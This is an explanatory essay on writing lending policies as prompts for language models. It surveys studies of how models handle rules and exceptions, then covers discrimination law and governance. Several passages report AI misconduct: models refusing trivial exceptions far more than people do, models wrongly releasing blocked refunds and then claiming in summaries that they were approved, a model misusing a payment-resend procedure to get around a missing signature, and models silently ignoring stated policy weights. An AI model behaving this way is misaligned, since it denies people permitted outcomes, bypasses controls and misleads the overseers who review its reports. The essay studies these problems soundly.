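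If no document settles how a rule applies to a case, a model can't look up the answer and someone has to choose an interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may present one reading of a disputed legal term as fact and leave out the others. A lending model could similarly state that "stable employment" excludes freelancers without mentioning that the term can be read to include them.

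The cancelled standing order is a different problem. The applicant clearly missed a payment, but refusing them doesn't serve the rule's purpose. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer called a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive if it misses cases within that purpose. The desk's rule is over-inclusive here, and it is also under-inclusive because it lets through someone who has met every payment by taking out another expensive loan.

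The bank could replace the rule with a standard, such as "refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Someone works out what a rule requires before cases arise, and what a standard requires when deciding a case. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. The desk applies its 35% limit to 1,200 applications a year, but it may see a cancelled standing order only once or twice. A language model reduces the work of applying a standard, but it may judge who is unlikely to repay by criteria that differ from the bank's.

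Economists describe a similar limit in contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party owes in every possible situation, and nobody writes one because foreseeing and negotiating them all would cost too much. People also leave gaps on purpose. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) gives the example of an athlete who avoids asking for an injury clause because the request might reveal an existing condition. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it matters who has the right to decide whatever an incomplete contract leaves open. A bank that gives its rules to a model faces the same question of who decides on exceptions.

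### Ten rules and sixty exceptions

DiSorbo and colleagues first published their experiment in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. Each of its ten scenarios described a role, a short rule and a request that broke the rule, at one of six levels of severity. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has set a $10 limit, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States decided all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations. The table shows how many made an exception in six of them.

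| Rule | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with at most $150 a month | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Take back shirts only in their original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
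| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The team put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most refused nearly every time, often regardless of how slight the violation was. OpenAI's o1 turned down the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

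In one scenario, a bank would lend only to people with a credit score of at least 580, and an otherwise exceptional applicant had fallen below that through hardship outside their control. The scores ranged from 279 to 579. Here, as elsewhere, the models were generally stricter than people.

The flour and the torn shirt are different kinds of exception. The shirt's buyer has a reason that the return policy didn't anticipate, and many participants said that the company was at fault. The flour is just close to the limit. If a bank accepts a score of 579 because it is close to 580, an applicant with 578 can make nearly the same argument, and so can one with 577. A bank that wants some tolerance around a limit can write it into the rule. It can't write in exceptions for reasons it hasn't thought of, so the torn shirt is the more informative case for a policy prompt.

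### Attempts to make models more flexible

The first remedy, telling models to reason with an ethical framework, made little difference. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three frameworks. When told to consider consequences, it answered that overspending might upset the friend. It cited the duty to follow instructions when told to consider duties, and trustworthiness when told to consider virtues.

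For the other remedies, the team measured the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write intermediate steps before it answers. Fine-tuning used people's yes-or-no decisions, called labels, either alone or with the explanations people had given.

| Model | Remedy | Average gap to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 45.3 |
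| GPT-4o-mini | Chain of thought | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | None | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on labels | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on explanations | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on labels | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on explanations | 21.9 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations were critical. Their GPT-4o results support this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with labels alone. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The team trained GPT-4o on 303 labels in each of four scenarios, but on 50 explanations in each of those four and the flour scenario. The Gemini comparison is cleaner because it used all ten scenarios and all 303 answers both with and without explanations.

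Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from a difference in randomness settings. The team ran the original GPT-4o and Gemini models with as little randomness as possible, so they nearly always gave the same answer to the same question. The fine-tuned models ran at their default settings, which allow more variation. A model that always delivers the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away makes the same choice as most people, but it still has a gap of 40 points because 40% of people refused. A model that sometimes refuses comes closer to people on this measure, although a bank would not want identical applications decided differently. The fine-tuned models were still much more lenient than the originals after the team removed most of the randomness, so the settings can't account for the whole effect.

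The new flexibility carried over to scenarios that weren't in a model's training data, where the gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The fine-tuned models' refusals followed the severity of each exception, so the models had not simply learned to say yes more often. The team checked this by rearranging the six severity levels in every possible order, and no other order matched people's refusals as well as the true one.

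### Whose exceptions, and who may grant them

The participants were members of the public who imagined themselves as loan officers or professors. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may keep closer to policy. A bank that fine-tuned a model on these answers would get the public's idea of a reasonable exception rather than its loan officers'. The bank's own files are a better source if they record why officers departed from the rulebook.

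An organisation may also want its rules applied strictly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a failure if a customer-service agent makes an unauthorised exception in response to an emotional appeal. The welfare counsellor in the experiment may have no legal power to give food stamps to a family one dollar over the limit, even if doing so seems sensible. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

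The yes-or-no format probably makes the models look less sensible than they are. A shopper could phone the friend about the extra cent, and a loan officer could ask a manager. GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price, but its answer counted only as a "no".

All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and each saw a single short rule right before the question. The same models might be less strict when given a long manual. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models judge whether a scenario broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then with the full set of rules around it. Depending on the model, the verdict changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. This may partly explain why models that refuse a one-cent exception also break rules in long handbooks. A bank can't assume that its model will be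 consistently too strict or too lax.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent work suggests that models can recognise when a rule's wording and its purpose come apart. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, a study they revised in August 2026, gave people and models a rule, the reason for it, and four kinds of case. For a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance, the cases were:

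- an unruly dog, which breaks the wording and defeats the purpose
- a well-trained guide dog, which breaks only the wording
- a naughty monkey, which defeats only the purpose
- a dinner with colleagues, which does neither

The rule's wording and purpose both affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule, and both affected the models' answers. This held for cases written after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published examples. For smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also responded to wording and purpose, but the team did not report how closely these two models matched people.

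Judging whether someone broke a rule is different from deciding what to do about it. A waiter can agree that the guide dog breaks the rule and still let it in. The study therefore shows that a model can use a purpose stated in its prompt to judge whether a rule was broken, but it does not show whether the purpose would change what the model decides to do.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models often recognise a reason against a rule but still refuse to help someone get around it. The study used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most involved rules that were unjust, obsolete or unfairly applied, or that deserved an exception. Across 18 configurations of models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the models refused 75.4% of the requests where the rule didn't deserve compliance. They engaged with the reason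 against the rule in 57.5% of cases, often without helping. In these requests, members of the public wanted to evade someone else's rule, which gives a model more cause for caution than a bank asking how to apply its own.

Models can also invent exceptions that the rules don't support. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence from 128 real criminal cases, along with the relevant statutes and comparable precedents. GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's in 94% of cases, and seven of its eight misses were closer to a mechanical application of the statute. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B missed 58 cases, and in 39 of them its outcome was closest to one that lawyers had written to rest on unsupported legal grounds. A bank using a small model may therefore need to worry more about invented exceptions than about rigidity.

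### Reasons and past exceptions in the prompt

DiSorbo and colleagues did not test prompts that stated a rule's purpose or listed earlier exceptions. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tested something closer to this, a general prompt instructing the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the consequences of following and breaking it before deciding. On 20 scenarios, GPT-4o made the intended decision in 19 with this prompt, 16 with no special prompt and 15 with ordinary chain of thought.

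A difference of three scenarios is weak evidence, particularly since Khan decided which answers were right. The one miss also shows a difficulty with the method. A user wanted to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked this as acceptable, but the model treated safety as a hard constraint and refused. Khan then described the refusal as the better behaviour. A bank can state in the prompt which rules are hard, so it shouldn't leave the model to decide.

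A past exception can lead a model to break the rule in a similar case. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small models processed a list of items, such as refunds that needed a manager's approval above $200. After correctly releasing one approved item, some models released a similar one that should have stayed blocked. Several then wrote in their summaries that the second item had been approved, when only the first had. A policy prompt should therefore state the fact that justified each exception and tell the model to look for that fact in the new file.

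The wording of exceptions matters too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on an invented law about spacecraft crews. The law requires pilots to have 500 flying hours and a licence unless they are 60 or older, but this age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. Models made mistakes on chains of exceptions like this one, so it is safer to write each outcome on a separate line. Models can also misuse an exception to get around a rule. In one run in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a small model couldn't make a payment because it lacked a second signature. The model eventually used a procedure meant only for resending payments that a bank had returned, although it had already noted that purpose.

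### Recording where a rule stops working

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) proposes a standard way to write down a rule's limits. Li and Zhao argue that organisations usually give a model the rule for ordinary cases, whereas experienced staff also know where the rule has failed, what to check and whom to ask. Their method has five steps, called OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT.

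The main example is customer support. OPEN contains a judgment that could turn out wrong, such as that staff should acknowledge a customer's feelings before discussing a solution. IS records when that judgment holds, for example when the customer is upset and hasn't yet asked for anything specific. BUT records a real failure, in which a customer kept asking how much money they would get back and became more frustrated each time the agent expressed sympathy.

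The two cases differ in what the customer needs, so staff should establish that first. Li and Zhao call such a question a "suspension" while its answer is unknown in the current case. The system can retrieve the answer if a database contains it, but should hand over the case and state the question if only a person can judge it. The rule "escalate complex cases" then becomes "escalate if you can't tell whether the customer wants sympathy or a specific remedy", which is much easier to follow.

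ACTION is the decision, and RESULT is the lesson from what happened next. The result may confirm the rule, change a limit or reveal a new consideration. If the customer rejects the refund because others received more, a better estimate of what they need won't explain the rejection, and the organisation has to add fairness to its list of considerations.

Li and Zhao also give a formula that limits how likely the next case is to reveal a consideration missing from the list, although it can't show that the list is complete. Suppose $T$ cases in a row have revealed no new consideration. With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability that the next case reveals one is at most

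$$1-\delta^{1/T}\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{T}.$$

After a year of 1,200 applications without a surprise, the bank could be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.25%. That still allows for about three surprises in the following year. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, that the mix of applications stays the same and that staff report failures. Li and Zhao warn that staff may stop reporting failures if records identify who made the mistake, which would make the list look complete.

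Li and Zhao acknowledge that they offer no empirical evidence that the method improves decisions. They include a small program to illustrate that if an organisation records only whether a rule's ordinary conditions hold, a case where the rule is known to fail looks the same as one where a crucial fact is missing, although the first needs a different action and the second needs a question. This logical point is true, but it doesn't show that staff can produce useful records or that a model will follow them. They suggest testing the same rules with and without the additions, including on cases that lack a crucial fact.

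The proposal is still useful as a checklist, and much of it comes from established methods. For example, researchers who study expertise have long interviewed specialists about difficult incidents. The proposal favours pairs of cases that differ in one respect, which needs some care for loans because the term of the loan and the applicant's time in the job matter in combination. The bank would need at least two pairs, one in which the second case has a shorter loan and one in which the second applicant has been in the job longer.

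### One loan rule, rewritten

The desk's rule on missed payments could look like this, with two invented exceptions:

> Rule: Refuse if the applicant has missed a loan payment in the past 24 months.
> Purpose: A missed payment can mean that someone is short of money or careless about debts.
> Past exception: The applicant's bank cancelled a standing order by mistake and confirmed this in writing. The applicant paid three days later. The credit manager approved the loan.
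> Past exception: The applicant was in hospital on the due date. Statements showed enough money in the account. The credit manager approved the loan.
> Refer to the credit manager if a document shows that the applicant had the money and the payment failed for another reason. Name the document.
> Refer if the applicant gives such a reason but the file contains no proof. Name the missing document.
> Refer if the applicant has missed no payments but has borrowed money to make them.
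> Refuse all other applicants with a missed payment. Never approve an exception yourself.

The rule's purpose and exceptions help the model decide which files a person should see, but only the credit manager can approve them. A mistaken referral then wastes a few minutes of the manager's time, which is less serious than the loan the bank could lose through a mistaken exception. If ordinary code also blocks automatic approval, the most an applicant can gain from a persuasive letter in the file is a referral.

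In lending, there is some evidence that models can flag exceptions for staff. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 applications against 36 rules and marked 11 of the 13 known departures from policy. It detected one of the other two but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the departure. The model also found problems that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and raised some false alarms. The test is too small to give a reliable error rate.

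The bank would have to test its own version, adding the purpose, the exceptions and the referral conditions one at a time. The test files should include some that resemble an exception but lack its justification, such as a standing order that failed because the account was empty. The bank should also count the referrals, because a model that refers every file never wrongly refuses anyone but saves the officers no work.

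## Which past policy should a model be given, and who decides?

Before a bank rewrites its rules for a model, it has to decide which policy the rules should express. Weller and Barkett name three possible targets: an organisation's past decisions, its stated commitments and current regulation. If the bank's management has changed its mind, the policy it now wants is a fourth possible target.

### One loan, four answers

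Suppose a woman applies to the loan desk in December 2026 for €9,000 over 60 months. She started her job eight months ago, after two years at home with a child. Total repayments would take 28% of her net income, and she has missed no payments. Her file contains nothing about her rent or childcare costs. The bank's new management has decided to lend to people in new jobs, but for at most 36 months.

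| Target | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past practice | Refuse | The desk refused 44 of 50 applicants who wanted a long loan in a new job |
| Stated policy | Approve | She passes both of the rulebook's tests |
| Current law | No approval yet | The bank must first find out what her expenses are |
| Policy the bank now wants | Offer 36 months | Management accepts new jobs for shorter loans |

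The legal answer comes from the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and may lend only if the applicant is likely to repay. This rules out some policies, but once the woman has sent the missing figures, the bank may still be free to choose between the other answers.

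Somebody approved the stated policy, although that person may have left years ago. Past practice draws on more experience, but perhaps nobody ever approved it. Management has the authority to set the policy it now wants, but the archive contains no decisions made under that policy, so no method of extracting rules from the 12,000 files will produce the 36-month limit. A bank that wants to change has to write the new policy, using the files as evidence.

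### Officers who disagree with each other

Past practice can be a poor target even if everyone approves of its values, because there may be no single practice to copy. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. They recommend measuring it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently.

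Underwriters at one insurance company priced the same risks, and the researchers measured the difference between each pair of prices as a percentage of the pair's average. Executives had expected about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. For staff who estimated the cost of claims, it was 43%. The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average for the same case. About half of the variance between judges came from some being harsher overall, and the rest from judges being harsh about different things.

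The bank's archive may not show this kind of disagreement, because only one officer decided each application. In a noise audit, eight officers might each decide the same 60 old files. If five refuse an applicant and three approve, two officers picked at random will disagree about that applicant 54% of the time.

Turning inconsistent decisions into one rule removes the noise but keeps any error the officers share. Kahneman and his co-authors use a standard equation:

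$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose an applicant's real risk of default is 8%. The officers' estimates average 12%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so their mean squared error is $4^2 + 5^2 = 41$. A rule that always gives the officers' average estimate has a mean squared error of 16, but it is still 4 points too pessimistic.

Averaging can also create a policy that nobody held. If half the officers refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 25% of income and the other half refuse above 35%, a rule fitted to their pooled decisions will put the limit near 30%. An applicant at 27%, whose result used to depend on which officer opened the file, will now always get the loan. Decisions become more consistent, but no manager chose the 30% limit.

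The result is worse if officers disagree about which facts matter. Suppose half of them always refuse long loans to people in new jobs, and the other half don't treat that combination as a reason to refuse. In the pooled records, these applicants have about an even chance of approval, so a minor fact such as being a tenant decides the outcome, although neither group would have let it. The bank should show the officers where they disagree and have a manager choose which policy to follow before anyone writes the rule.

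An archive can also mix policies from different periods. If the desk became cautious about new jobs during two years of layoffs and relaxed afterwards, weights estimated from all ten years would not describe any period correctly. Estimating the weights separately for each year would show the change.

### Refused applicants leave no outcome

When the bank has refused an applicant, it can't settle such disagreements by checking which officers were right, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

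Of the 50 people in new jobs who wanted a long loan, the desk approved six. If one of the six defaulted, the observed default rate is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 64%. The six were probably also unusual, since an officer saw some reason to make an exception for them. The bank therefore can't tell from its records whether the desk's most distinctive habit, refusing these applicants, saved it a great deal of money or lost it 44 good customers.

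Inconsistency between officers helps a little here. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem with bail, because they couldn't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. They compared judges who received similar cases but released different shares of defendants. A bank that assigned files to officers more or less at random could likewise check whether the lenient officers' extra loans were repaid. It still couldn't learn whether applicants whom every officer would refuse would have repaid.

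The bank could also approve a few borderline applicants as a trial, within its legal duty to lend only where repayment is likely. But the desk handles only about five long loans to people in new jobs each year, so gathering the evidence would take many years. Until then, the bank should label the rule as a guess about risk.

### Forbidden criteria, open and hidden

A summary of past decisions can include a forbidden criterion explicitly, in a line such as "being a foreign national is a moderate indicator of refusal". Anyone who reads the prompt can find and delete that line. A proxy, a permitted fact that stands in for a forbidden one, is harder to spot.

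Deleting the forbidden cue from the data before estimating the weights can create a proxy. Suppose officers marked down foreign nationals, with a standardised weight of −0.5, and paid no attention to how recently someone had moved house. Recent moves and foreign nationality have a correlation of 0.6 among the applicants. In a linear equation with only these two cues, leaving out nationality changes the weight on a recent move to

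$$b'_{\text{move}} = b_{\text{move}} + \rho\, b_{\text{nationality}} = 0 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.3.$$

The summary would then count a recent move against applicants, although the officers never cared about it. A model that follows the summary will continue to disadvantage foreign nationals through a rule that looks harmless. The analyst should instead estimate the weights with the forbidden cue, here nationality, included and leave it out when applying them, as the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011 for statistical profiling. In this example, the weight on a recent move then stays at zero. This method requires the bank to have data on the characteristics it must ignore, and data protection law restricts some of these, such as ethnic origin, particularly strictly.

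A language model can also add a proxy that is in neither the prompt nor the records. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which Google's small model Gemma 3 12B decided 2,191 loan applications in versions that differed only in the quality of the English. Flawless English raised the approval rate by about 3.5 percentage points, but the model mentioned language in only 1% of cases. In one pair, it noted the applicant's low credit score both times but reached opposite decisions. Poor English often reflects where someone grew up. Guidance that favours "clear, well-prepared applications" could strengthen this effect, and nobody would find it by reading the model's reasons.

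### Equal-treatment law and the EU AI Act

EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit discrimination based on race, ethnic origin or sex in access to services, including loans. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of the characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The desk's habit about new jobs could be indirect discrimination if it mainly affects women returning from childcare. The bank would then have to justify the rule, which is difficult when its records don't show whether such applicants repay.

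The new Consumer Credit Directive extends the protection to nationality, place of residence and the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age, disability and language. Lenders may still offer different terms where objective criteria justify them.

Statistical accuracy alone does not make a decision policy lawful. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a credit company whose scoring used sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The company had refused credit to a man with no record of payment defaults, who would have received it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The company relied on how groups had repaid in the past, and the tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine.

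The EU AI Act adds duties about how a lender builds and supervises the system. It classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk, as Weller and Barkett note. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit assessor with its own prompt probably counts as a provider, and would then have the heavier duties.

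These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect equal-treatment law, which already applies to loan decisions, whether an officer or a model makes them.

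Data protection law also limits automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A decision may therefore still count as automated if an officer routinely confirms the model's answer.

### What developers' specifications permit

Model developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines. A bank that builds a loan assistant through OpenAI's programming interface is a developer in this sense, so the model should follow the bank's policy prompt unless a higher-ranked rule forbids it.

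The root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those on contributing to physical harm or breaking laws. In one example, a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model should write it without the exclusion. The model may write one that says "no parents". A bank could not simply adopt that distinction, because marking down loan applicants for being parents may amount to indirect sex discrimination.

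The version with these examples dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to developers' authority in either revision.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares an organisation that deploys Claude to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow even unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. An organisation may not direct Claude to take clearly illegal action against users, such as illegal discrimination. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than deliberately hand over weaker work. When a bank uploads a loan applicant's file, the applicant is usually not a user, so their protection depends more on the constitution's general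 rules about harm to other people.

Both documents are clearest about open discrimination. A model would accept a rule about recent moves because it reads one application at a time and can't calculate how the rule affects different nationalities, so the bank has to do that calculation itself.

### Deference or refusal

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for deference because the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer's training affects thousands of organisations at once, whereas a bank answers to its regulator and the courts for its lending policy and can correct a mistake without changing how other lenders' models behave.

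Models sometimes depart from lawful instructions. An Ivey Business School article describes experiments in which the economist Joshua Foster told models to maximise shareholders' profit and choose among several wages, all of which employees would accept. The models would not choose the lowest wage, and their responses described paying it as unethical. The article gives no figures on how often this happened. This is a problem for the firm partly because many people would agree with the models' choice, so the firm may not notice that a supplier's idea of fair pay has replaced its own.

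One reason for a model to refuse some policies is that applicants never agreed to them and usually can't read them. OpenAI justifies giving developers wide latitude partly by competition, since businesses that restrict their users too much should lose them to rivals. That reasoning fits a shopping assistant better than a loan desk, because a bank loses nothing it values when applicants it wants to reject go elsewhere. Replacing human staff with a fully obedient model would also remove a check, because a loan officer told to reject foreigners can object or tell the regulator. Under the Model Spec, a model may push back, but it should not act on its own to enforce law or morality.

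Weller and Barkett suggest that the most useful model would adopt a legitimate policy and resist an illegitimate one. This seems right for an openly unlawful criterion, provided the model states its refusal and a named person at the bank receives it. Silently adjusting the policy is much worse, because a model could drop a lawful rule in the same way. The models in the credit study ignored the stated weights on protected attributes without saying so. The bank also can't rely on refusal to prevent discrimination, because the model would still apply a proxy it doesn't recognise.

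### Audit first, calibrate afterwards

Weller and Barkett distinguish two uses of an extracted policy. An organisation can calibrate a model by measuring how far its weights are from a legitimate target and adjusting the prompt to bring them closer. It can also audit a policy by making the weights visible so that people can judge them. An audit can use any informative comparison, even one that isn't a legitimate target.

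For the loan desk, the audit should come first. The analyst estimates weights from the old decisions, separately by officer and by year, with protected characteristics included. The bank then checks which permitted cues differ between groups, runs the noise audit and marks the rules that no repayment data can confirm. Someone then has to decide whether to keep, change or drop each habit. Only the resulting rules go into the prompt.

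Once the bank has changed any part of its policy, the recorded decisions are no longer a fair test of the model. If the bank now offers 36-month loans to people in new jobs, and the model correctly offers them, its decisions will differ from all 44 old refusals. The credit manager should therefore decide a few hundred old files again under the new policy, without seeing the original decisions, and the bank should calibrate the model against the new decisions.

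The audit has to continue after the model is in use. Weller and Barkett recommend that it cover the model's cue weights as well as its accuracy and its results for different groups. Asking the model how much weight it gives each cue is no substitute for auditing its decisions. In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, although that status had little weight in its decisions.

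### Who approves, dates and revises the prompt

Economists use agency theory to study what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose characteristics and actions it can't fully see. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply the theory to organisations that adopt language models. Before adoption, the organisation can't see what values a model has learned, which the theory calls hidden characteristics. It can test the model itself, which is called screening, or rely on signals such as the developer's published documentation. After adoption, it can't see everything the model does, which the theory calls hidden actions, so it has to monitor the model.

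The theory's other remedy, bonding, ties the agent's reward to the principal's interests, as a bonus does. Foster points out that a firm can't motivate a model with pay. Pay can still motivate the people who write the prompt, who are also agents of the bank. A sales manager with a bonus for loan volume has a reason to loosen the wording, and an officer may want the prompt to preserve a personal habit. The bank should therefore separate drafting from approval. The credit manager could write the draft with the officers, compliance staff could check it for unlawful criteria and proxies, and a risk committee whose pay doesn't depend on the number of loans could approve it.

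OpenAI's procedure for changing its Model Spec is a useful comparison. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company also publishes test scenarios so that people can see where models depart from the Spec. OpenAI's timing would not suit a bank, because OpenAI usually writes the document for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, while a policy prompt has to contain the rules in force on the day of the decision.

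Each version of the prompt needs a short record, for example:

> Version 3 of the consumer loan prompt is in force from 1 December 2026 and is due for review by 1 June 2027. It lets applicants with less than a year in the job borrow for up to 36 months. Until now the desk refused most of their requests for longer loans. The change is a management decision, and repayment data cover only six such loans. The credit manager drafted this version, compliance checked it, and the risk committee approved it. It was tested with the model version in use, on 300 files decided again under this policy.

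The bank should store the version number with every decision so that staff can find the rules that applied if an applicant complains a year later. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant whose assessment involved automated processing can request an explanation and a human review. Good reasons to revise the prompt before its review date include a pattern in applicants' complaints, a new law, an updated model, and an unintended change in the approval rate.
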